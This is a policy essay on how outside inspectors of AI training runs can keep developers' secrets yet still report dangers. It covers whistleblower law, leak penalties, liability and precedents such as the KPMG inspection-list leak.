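METR staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and they should avoid blanket statements. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but they should not say that no company has a model close to a certain ability, because that might draw on tests nobody else has seen. METR also warns staff about denying that they have access to a model. If they denied it whenever they lacked access, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had it. METR warns about betting on prediction markets because a bet based on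 inside knowledge could tip off other traders. Information can leak in more ordinary ways, such as through calendar entries with revealing names that appear on meeting-room screens, or through poorly soundproofed rooms.

METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. This is especially useful for recipe inspections, where a small remark about an abandoned experiment could be valuable and the person who made it might never realise. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of privacy, and staff have to justify lowering it.

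Restricting information to project teams limits how much a departing inspector could take to a rival, but team members still see the most valuable material. The restriction also leaves an inspector with fewer colleagues to consult about an alarming discovery. METR's published account covers leak prevention but does not describe how a staff member would report a danger to someone outside.

### When an inspector should not stay silent

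An inspector who finds a banned training run has to be able to tell someone with the power to stop it. In a compulsory inspection, that would usually be the authority that sent the inspector. A voluntary assessor may have no such authority to report to. The terms Transluce published, for example, let it take concerns to OpenAI's executives and a board committee but don't mention a regulator.

Leaving disclosure to the developer can delay it. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other whistleblower advocates argued that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. They also wrote that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

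If inspectors had an unlimited right to go public, they could publish a rival's most valuable methods under the pretext of a safety warning, or publish them in good faith after misreading a log. Developers would then have a strong reason to show inspectors as little as possible. Confidential reporting to a public authority avoids most of these problems, provided the authority can keep a secret and is willing to act.

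### Which laws protect a report

Existing laws protect some confidential reports, but only some of them cover an outside inspector.

| Law | Who can report | To whom | About what | Does it cover an outside inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer | A suspected violation of law | Yes, against trade-secret claims |
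| California's SB 53 | A developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | No |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | A registered auditor's employees | The Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that runs the register | Breaches by the auditor | Yes, but only about their own employer |
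| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, contractors' staff and others | National or EU authorities, and the public as a last resort | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Generally yes |

The American immunity is the most useful for an inspector in the United States. It applies if someone discloses a secret in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed in court under seal. Agreements with employees, contractors and consultants should mention the immunity, and an employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to tell.

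But the immunity has limits. It covers liability under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, so a developer could still try to sue for breach of the agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting a crime. It protects individuals, which may not include an organisation like METR, and does not cover disclosures to foreign governments. It also requires a suspected violation of law. No federal law currently bans agentic reinforcement learning, so an assessor who found it today would probably have nothing to report under this provision unless the developer had also deceived a regulator.

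Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from preventing certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the act, and from retaliating against those who do. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an employee who discovered a forbidden training run would have to link it to a danger on that scale or to a breach of SB 53. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Inspectors could do so too, but the law does not protect them if the developer then sues.

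AB 1405 regulates auditors, but the enacted text on CalMatters protects an auditor's employees only when they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking AB 1405. The law would protect an employee who reported that their firm had hidden a conflict of interest, but not one who reported that the audited company was running a secret training programme.

The EU offers the broadest protection. Its directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' employees. If they have reasonable grounds to think a disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. They can report directly to an authority, and the AI Office has run an anonymous online reporting tool since November 2025. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent.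 The main weakness is geographical, because the directive works through national laws and an inspector at an American non-profit in San Francisco may be unable to rely on any of them.

Officials have separate protections. An American official who believes their agency is suppressing a finding can go to its inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints. These channels would matter if political appointees wanted a particular developer cleared, but they would not help a university or non-profit specialist who worked on the same inspection and was not a federal employee.

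### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised the related question of how freely a developer's own staff may talk to outside investigators. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing secrets with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures" and did not name an organisation.

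Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI orally cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni recalled hearing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

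Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs or leaking information to the press about new model designs. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They said Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also said OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove Wang's old access to an executive's email, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

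OpenAI disputed this account, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

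OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information as the reason it dismissed the researchers, while Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Neither side has publicly identified a document or message that Korbak should not have shared with METR. The evidence therefore does not establish that a trade secret reached METR, or that OpenAI used its rules as a pretext. Koch treated the episode as proof that companies cannot police themselves, but these facts do not prove that. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI should at least have told him privately what he did wrong.

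The effect on reporting is also uncertain. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had frightened their former coworkers, and asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Their claim about fear is plausible, though they have an obvious interest in making it. An employee who saw a colleague lose a job after talking to METR would probably be more cautious with the next investigator, even if the official reason for the dismissal was different.

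OpenAI's November list of employees who may speak freely with Apollo's assessors at least protects the people on it, since they know they have permission. But NPR reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else, so an engineer who is not on the list could not discreetly tell them about a hidden training run. It is not known whether the dismissals prompted the list.

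American whistleblower laws would give that engineer little protection. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so they are not among the recipients covered by SB 53. The federal immunity covers disclosures made "directly or indirectly" to officials. That might include a conversation with an inspector appointed by a government agency, but the argument for including one with a voluntary assessor would be much weaker. A law on training inspections should therefore protect employees who answer an inspector's questions truthfully, as well as the inspectors.

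### A rule for confidential warnings

A workable rule would let an inspector report to a designated public authority, in confidence and without telling the developer first. The inspector would need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had broken a training rule or was creating a serious danger to life. The report could contain only what the authority needed to find and check the evidence. Nobody could sue or punish the inspector, their employer or any of the developer's staff who helped for such a report, whether under trade-secret law or a contract, and no agreement could waive this protection. All other confidentiality duties would continue.

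Inspectors should also be able to report to a second recipient, such as a specialist judge, if the authority does nothing within perhaps two weeks. If the judge does not act either and the danger is imminent, the inspector should be allowed to warn the public that a danger exists, but not to publish the training recipe.

Suppose a law bans agentic reinforcement learning, and an inspector at Developer A finds logs of a run that does not appear in the declared recipe. Each session contains about 60 tool calls and a reward for finishing the job. An engineer mentions that the run will end in nine days. If the inspector had to raise this with Developer A first, the company could finish the run or delete the logs.

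Under the rule, the inspector tells the authority that same evening. The report gives the run's identifier, its dates, the location of the logs and two sentences on why the run appears to break the law. It leaves out the reward design, the data mixture and the earlier failed attempts, because the authority can find the run without them. The next morning the authority orders A to pause the run and preserve its records, without naming the engineer, and sends a vetted specialist to read the records on A's premises.

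If the specialist finds that the inspector was right, the authority can stop the run without anything valuable having left the building. The inspector might also be wrong, for example because the logs came from a test of a finished model and the "reward" was only a score that never changed the model's weights. A would have lost a day or two of computing time, which could be expensive, but the inspector would keep the protection because he or she had reasonable grounds. To discourage careless reports, the authority could remove from its roster anyone who repeatedly raised alarms without checking obvious explanations.

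A year later the inspector joins Developer B and suggests a reward like the one in A's logs. This breaks the agreement, because the protection covered only the earlier warning to the authority. A would still have to discover the breach and prove it.

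## Penalties for leaks and who pays for the damage

If Developer A proved that a former inspector had sold or used its secrets, the punishment would depend mostly on who had employed the inspector and in which country. No major jurisdiction appears to have an offence written for people who inspect AI training, so prosecutors would have to rely on existing laws about officials, tax records or trade secrets.

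### The offences that exist

The table lists the main American and British offences. The EU leaves it to member states to set criminal penalties for leaking trade secrets, so the table uses Germany as an example.

| Who | Offence | Mental element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal official | Disclosing trade secrets learned at work (18 U.S.C. 1905) | None in the text | 1 year, a fine and loss of the job |
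| Holder of US tax data | Disclosing tax returns or related information (26 U.S.C. 7213) | Wilful | 5 years and a $5,000 fine |
| US drug official, or anyone else with the information | Revealing a trade secret obtained under the drug laws, or using it to one's own advantage (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) | None for the basic offence | 1 year, or 3 for a repeat offence or intent to defraud or mislead |
| Anyone in the US | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Knowing, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that the owner will be harmed | 10 years and a $250,000 fine |
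| Anyone in the US | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Knowing, and intending or knowing that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | 15 years and a $5 million fine |
| Staff of UK financial regulators, and experts they appoint | Disclosing confidential information (Financial Services and Markets Act 2000) | None, but there is a defence for people who had no reason to suspect it was confidential and took reasonable care | 2 years |
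| Anyone in the UK with a link to a foreign power | Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets (National Security Act 2023) | Knew, or should have known, that they had no authority | 14 years |
| German officials and formally sworn experts | Revealing or exploiting business secrets (Criminal Code, sections 203 and 204) | Intent | 1 year for revealing, 2 for exploiting or for revealing for gain |
| Anyone in Germany | Breach of trade secrets (Trade Secrets Act, section 23) | Intent, plus a motive such as gain, competition or harm | 3 years, or 5 in serious cases |

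Section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* would apply to an inspector from the American AI centre, but it is a weak law. Its maximum sentence is one year, and it covers only a few private specialists, such as company staff on a formal exchange with an agency. The text requires no particular state of mind, but in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) an appeals court required proof that the official knew the information was confidential. Prosecutors seldom use the law. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions for the 2026 fiscal year.

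Tax records have much better protection. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, Congress changed the offence of leaking them from a one-year misdemeanour to a five-year felony in 1976, and extended it to former staff and contractors' employees. A government contractor could therefore go to prison for five years for leaking a developer's tax return, but might not break section 1905 by leaking the developer's training recipe.

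An older offence in the same part of the tax code fits a recipe inspection more closely. It applies to an official who reveals the "operations, style of work, or apparatus" of a manufacturer they visited on duty. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. A court would have to decide whether an AI developer counts as a "manufacturer or producer".

Unlike section 1905, the drug law and section 204 of the German code punish the use of a secret. Under rules like these, a former inspector who quietly used Developer A's results at Developer B could be guilty.

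The general offence of trade secret theft, section 1832, applies to every inspector in the United States, whoever employs them. Its weakness is that prosecutors have to prove the inspector meant someone to profit. An inspector who posted a training recipe online in protest might therefore escape conviction, and one who accidentally left a laptop on a train would commit no crime under this section.

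Britain has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), where a student had obtained an exam paper before the exam, the court held that confidential information is not property that a person can steal. If an inspector from the British institute sold a recipe to an American company, with no foreign government involved, prosecutors might charge the inspector with fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Financial Services and Markets Act would not apply, because it protects only information that financial regulators receive.

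### Why fraud law may not fill the gap

American prosecutors have often charged government leaks as fraud, because wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. They must prove that the defendant set out to obtain money or property. The main question in David Blaszczak's case was whether a regulator's confidential information counts as property.

Blaszczak had worked at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that decides what American public health insurance pays for treatments, and later became a consultant to hedge funds. Prosecutors said a CMS employee told him about planned payment cuts and that he passed the news to traders, who bet against the companies that would lose money. In 2018 a jury convicted Blaszczak, the employee and two traders of fraud and related offences, and an appeals court upheld the convictions the next year.

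In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that officials who closed lanes on a bridge to punish a mayor had exercised regulatory power and had not aimed to take property. The Justice Department then conceded that the Blaszczak fraud convictions could not stand, and in December 2022 the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that CMS was a regulator with nothing to sell, and that its advance plans had no economic value to the agency itself. The ruling also undermined the prosecution of KPMG staff who had obtained their regulator's inspection plans.

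A training recipe is more likely than the CMS plans to count as property, because it belongs to a company that spent money on it and hopes to profit from it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's unpublished business information as property under fraud law. An inspector who tricked their way into A's records and sold the recipe would probably be taking A's property, even if they worked for the government.

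The problem is information that the inspecting body creates. An inspector might know that the authority will order A to pause its largest training run on Monday, that a draft finding goes against A, or that a team will arrive at B unannounced next week. Traders would pay for the first two, and B would pay for the third. None of this information is A's or B's trade secret, and after *Blaszczak* it may not be the authority's property either.

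That is a good reason to create a new offence instead of relying on fraud. Like the tax law, it could cover officials, contractors and former staff, with a maximum sentence of perhaps five years. It should protect the authority's unpublished plans and findings as well as the developer's secrets. It should also prohibit deliberate use as well as disclosure. Buyers should face the same penalty. The tax law already punishes anyone who obtains a tax return by offering something valuable for it.

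The new offence would also need limits. It should not cover honest mistakes, because good specialists might then refuse the work. Employers should deal with carelessness through discipline. The offence would also have to exempt confidential warnings to the authority. The ban on use should exempt general skills, as an inspector's agreement would, so that nobody risks prison because of a vague hunch.

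### The contractor who leaked tax returns

The case of Charles Littlejohn shows how the tax offence applies to an outsider with official access. According to the appeal ruling in FindLaw's *United States of America, Appellee v. Charles Edward Littlejohn, Appellant*, Littlejohn took a job as a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2017 so he could steal and leak President Trump's tax returns. He worked for the contractor Booz Allen, which also evaluates AI systems for clients.

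Littlejohn understood the IRS's controls well. He searched its database in general terms to hide his interest in the president, and moved the data through a private website to avoid systems that detect ordinary downloads. He gave Trump's returns to the *New York Times* in 2019. He also leaked the records of about 7,600 wealthy people and 600 entities to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Prosecutors did not charge him until September 2023, about three years after the *Times* began publishing.

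He pleaded guilty to a single count. Sentencing guidelines suggested between a year and 18 months, but the judge imposed the maximum of five years and a $5,000 fine. In July 2026 the appeals court upheld the sentence, accepting that only the maximum would do enough to deter other officials and contractors from doing the same.

Littlejohn would have been hard to screen out. He had no criminal record, and 29 friends and relatives wrote to the judge in his support. He wanted voters to see the president's returns and taxpayers to learn how little tax the richest Americans paid, and he did not want money. An AI inspector could have a similar motive, such as believing that the public ought to see how a dangerous model was trained. A confidential channel for warnings would help with some inspectors like this, but not with one who wanted to publicize conduct that was legal.

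An AI inspector who leaked might face a lighter sentence. The judge in this case gave great weight to the attack on a sitting president and to the thousands of people who still feared further articles, whereas a leaked training recipe would usually harm one large company.

### The engineer who took Google's AI secrets

The best-known prosecution for stealing an AI company's training technology is that of Linwei Ding, who was a Google employee rather than an inspector. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the chips, networking and software Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company, which offered him a senior post,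 and then founded another.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The theft convictions stood, although Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

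Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today. He is appealing.

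The Wire China reported that Ding's lawyers said the material he copied consisted of personal notes to help him remember his work, and that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. An inspector caught with notes at home could give a similar explanation. A rule that all notes stay in the developer's building would make that explanation much less believable.

Courts can be much harsher. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from his employer, was sentenced to 46 months in prison and fined $100,000 for one count of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department. The files included technology for detecting missile launches, which probably made the judge take the theft more seriously. Because sentences vary this much, an inspector tempted to leak could not predict the punishment and might reasonably hope for one as light as Ding's.

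The US government has also punished companies connected to Ding, imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities in October 2026 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government would be less likely to use sanctions against an American rival, but a court could fine the rival heavily. Under section 1832, an organisation can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the stolen secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided. If a stolen recipe saved B $100 million, B could owe $300 million.

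### A worked example of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about such penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

Suppose a rival secretly offers an inspector $5 million for A's recipe, and there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the leak and proves it. To deter the inspector, the penalty must exceed $25 million, because a 20% chance of losing $25 million is an expected loss of $5 million. Few inspectors own that much, so a court could impose such a fine but never collect it. If the chance rose to 50%, a penalty just over $10 million would be enough.

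Prison and professional bans can make up some of the difference, because they take away things other than savings. The next table shows how likely detection would have to be, assuming that the inspector would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison and that a lifetime ban from working for AI developers or inspecting them would cost the inspector $400,000 a year for 15 years, or $6 million.

| Penalty | Cost to the inspector | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $5 million |
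|---|---|---|
| One year in prison | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| One year and a ban | $7 million | 71% |
| Five years and a ban | $11 million | 45% |
| Ten years and a ban | $16 million | 31% |
| Ten years, a ban and confiscation of the $5 million | $21 million | 24% |

At a 20% chance of detection, none of these would deter the inspector. The table probably overstates how much the longer sentences deter, since most people care less about their ninth year in prison than their first, and judges rarely impose the maximum. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, found that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

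The ban provides much of the deterrence in this example and costs the state little. It would have to apply to employers as well as to the inspector, so that a developer would break the law by hiring a banned inspector. Removing an auditor from California's register would not be enough, because the auditor could still take a job training models. American drug law already lets the regulator bar some offenders from working for drug companies.

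Better detection would probably help most. A developer could give each inspector a slightly different copy of a document, with harmless changes to a few settings, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. An independent reviewer could check inspectors' searches as well as their downloads, since Littlejohn got past controls on downloads. A rival's employees are often the only people who know that it bought a secret, and a share of the fine would give them a reason to report it.

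An inspection scheme also gives developer A an advantage it would lack in an ordinary trade secret case, because the public authority can see its rival B's training recipe even though A cannot. If A made a credible complaint, the authority could compare the two recipes under seal and check whether B's records contained experiments that explained its choices. This would still not detect whether B had used leaked information to skip experiments.

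The calculation doesn't fit every leak. Littlejohn had no financial gain to weigh against prison, and someone who loses a laptop never makes the calculation. Penalties would also do little to deter knowledge transfer. If a former inspector earned an extra $5 million at B by using what they remembered, and the chance of proving it was 2%, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than $250 million to deter them. No realistic sentence comes close, so protection has to come mainly from limiting what inspectors see and where they work next.

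### Who could compensate the developer

Punishing an inspector does not repay the developer. A could sue the inspector, but few individuals could pay for the loss of a recipe that took hundreds of people to develop. A could also sue B under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 if B knew or had reason to know that the secret was stolen. A court can award A's losses and B's unjust gains, and up to double damages if B acted wilfully and maliciously. B is the fairest source of the money because it profited. But if the recipe ends up on a public website, or with a company beyond the reach of American courts, A will have nobody worth suing except whoever sent the inspector.

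The leading American precedent for government inspectors is *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005). Jerome Stevens made a thyroid drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) details of its manufacturing process to get the drug approved. The company alleged that the FDA put trade secrets from its application on the agency's website, where competitors could read them. Jerome Stevens sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation for some wrongs by federal employees.

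The government relied on an exception that protects officials' policy choices. The appeals court rejected that defence for the disclosure because the law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets, which leaves them no choice. The ruling awarded the company no money but let its claim go ahead. An AI developer could use the same argument if the American centre accidentally published part of the developer's training recipe.

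The precedent is less useful for a deliberate leak. The Act covers employees acting within the scope of their jobs, and an inspector who sells a training recipe for private gain is probably acting outside it. The Act also excludes independent contractors. The state is therefore more likely to pay for an official's mistake than for a planned theft, which developers fear most.

Littlejohn's victims faced a similar problem. Tax law lets people sue the government when its employees wrongly disclose their returns, and Ken Griffin, a hedge fund billionaire, sued the IRS. The government argued that it was not responsible because Littlejohn worked for a contractor. Griffin dropped the case in 2024 after the IRS publicly apologised. A law on AI inspections could prevent this argument by making the state liable for everyone it appoints.

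European law has been somewhat more generous. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission about its illegal pricing practices, and the Commission handed over documents that helped the company identify him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half his losses. It held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had not warned the Commission that papers he supplied could give him away. The case established that the Commission can owe damages for failing to protect a confidence, though it concerned an informant's identity rather than a trade secret.

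### Audit firms, insurers and liability caps

A private firm that sends an inspector may not have to pay for a deliberate leak unless its contract clearly says so. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which he had been given to pass to the company's outside auditors. Skelton got eight years in prison, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons did not have to compensate the staff, because he had been pursuing a personal grudge. An inspection contract should therefore state that the firm pays for its employees' deliberate leaks as well as their mistakes.

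Leaks also damage the employer's business. Booz Allen told the appeals court that Littlejohn's crime had hurt its reputation and brought "baseless lawsuits", according to Law360's *USA v. Charles Littlejohn*. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled all its contracts with the company, citing the leak. The risk of losing a major client gives a large contractor a strong reason to supervise its staff, but the contractor's lost revenue does not compensate the victims.

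Insurance could provide some compensation. Professional indemnity policies commonly pay for clients' losses from a firm's mistakes. But insurers will not normally cover a person's own deliberate wrongdoing, and many policies exclude claims about trade secrets, so inspection firms would need a policy written for the purpose. The insurer would probably insist on controls such as locked devices and regular checks of access logs, which would be useful anyway.

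Unlimited liability would drive good inspectors away. Suppose a specialist earns $60,000 for a six-week inspection and has a one in 1,000 chance of accidentally causing a leak that costs the developer $200 million. The specialist's expected liability is $200,000, more than three times the fee. A sensible specialist would refuse, and an insurer would have to charge more than the job pays. Large consultancies could afford the risk more easily than METR or a university, so the work would move to firms with fewer people who can read reinforcement-learning logs.

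Inspectors who did accept the risk might protect themselves by asking to see less. An inspector who could be ruined if a reward specification leaked has a good reason not to ask for it, even when the finding depends on it.

A cap on liability would help, provided it did not cover deliberate leaks. Germany's rules for company auditors, who may not disclose or exploit their clients' secrets, are a useful model. Their liability for the audit of a listed company is capped at €16 million if they breach their duties through ordinary negligence, but is unlimited if they act intentionally or with gross negligence.

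In a compulsory AI inspection, individual inspectors could be liable only for deliberate or reckless leaks. Their firm would pay for other leaks up to an insured limit of perhaps $20 million, and for its employees' deliberate leaks up to the same amount. The state would cover proven losses above that limit, because it ordered the inspection, and could then try to recover the money from any rival that had knowingly benefited.

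Taxpayers might fairly object to insuring some of the world's richest companies, so a levy on developers could pay for the scheme instead. A yearly levy of $10 million on each of five developers would raise $50 million a year, enough to build up a reserve if leaks were rare. The fund should not pay inspectors' fees, so that developers have no say over which inspectors get work.

Valuing the loss would still be difficult. A would have an incentive to overstate the value of every abandoned experiment, while a court might find proof of only a modest loss. A specialist judge could examine the records in private, start from what it cost A to develop the leaked methods, and then estimate how much of that cost a rival had avoided. The judge would assign no value to anything the field had already published.

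Compensation should cover only leaks, not the effects of an honest finding. If an inspector correctly reported a forbidden training run, A might lose customers, investors and months of work worth far more than its recipe. If A could sue over those losses, or even threaten to, small evaluators would have a strong reason to soften their reports.

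## What financial audit and bank supervision show

Auditors and bank examiners have read companies' confidential records for generations, so finance has far more experience than the AI industry with what happens when such people change jobs. In two cases from the 2010s, an inspector accepted an ordinary job offer from a private firm, and the move led directly to a leak. Friends who had stayed at the regulator supplied much of the material in both cases.

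### KPMG and the secret inspection list

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Each year it chooses some of a firm's audits and checks whether the auditors did enough work to support their conclusions. It keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, because an audit team that knew early that its work had been chosen could improve its files before the inspectors arrived.

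KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in these inspections, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, later investigated how it tried to improve. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, the PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG responded partly by recruiting Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team inspecting it.

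Shortly before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files that he thought might be useful in his new job. They included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection, and the criteria for choosing the audits. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about the PCAOB's plans. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality, told him the next day to be open with such information and to remember who paid him. Within days Sweet's direct superior, Thomas Whittle, asked for the list and received it.

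KPMG seems not to have changed any audit files in response to the 2015 list, because it had already locked nearly all of them. Later leaks did more damage. Sweet was urging KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB, and in May 2015 she sent him a confidential document he had asked for. The SEC's 2018 order of the same name, against Holder and four others, alleges that about two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff she had stepped aside from KPMG work to seek a job at the firm. In June she gave Sweet more inside information. Her declaration kept her off KPMG inspections, but she could still learn about them and tell Sweet.

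Holder joined KPMG in August 2015. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. According to the 2018 order, Wada had moved to inspecting another firm and had no legitimate reason to open KPMG's records in the database, but he could still open them after a warning.

His list reached KPMG while staff could still edit the files, because auditors at the time had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble their final records. KPMG reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list, suggested revisions, and told the audit teams that this was routine. In that year's inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had tested the banks' general allowances for bad loans, previously a weak area. It singled out two of the seven audits as unusually good. After the leak was discovered, it inspected ten other bank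 audits and found deficiencies in six.

Wada supplied more names in early 2017, including a list of 47 companies. The SEC found that Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". When Sweet warned one KPMG partner that an inspection was coming, the partner suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. By then almost two years had passed since Sweet took the files, and the regulator had not noticed, even though the firm's results had suddenly improved in the area where it had been weakest.

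A smaller episode is closer to what an AI developer would fear. In April 2016, when a KPMG partner was trying to win a Spanish bank's audit business, Sweet sent him confidential inspection comments describing what another audit firm had done wrong at a different Spanish bank. KPMG could then use a competitor's private failures in its sales pitch, much as one AI developer might use what an inspector had learned about another's failed experiments.

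In March 2019, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy. According to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*, Middendorf received a year and a day in prison and Wada nine months, each followed by three years of supervised release. Holder, Sweet, Whittle and another KPMG partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty that June, which also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams.

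None of these convictions survived. After the *Blaszczak* ruling on whether a regulator's plans count as property, the government conceded that its evidence was insufficient. In December 2023 the appeals court sent Middendorf's and Wada's cases back for dismissal (King & Spalding), and Britt was cleared the next month (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged*, 2024). Courts also threw out the convictions of Sweet, Whittle and Holder, including Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, which *Blaszczak* did not affect (Bloomberg Law, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*).

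Penalties outside the criminal courts lasted longer. In April 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, the largest penalty it had imposed on an individual in a settled case. The KPMG employees whom prosecutors charged had also all lost their jobs.

### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed

Rohit Bansal had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks in its region, as the lead examiner of a mid-sized New York bank. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which was advising the same bank on a possible merger. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a ruling in the case against his manager at Goldman, Joseph Jiampietro, calls the bank he had examined Bank A.

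When Bansal left the New York Fed, he signed a form that barred him for a year from knowingly accepting pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of Bank A or its parent company. Goldman was neither, and its outside lawyers concluded that the form ruled out only direct dealings with Bank A and that he could work on the bank's affairs inside Goldman. On Bansal's first day, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

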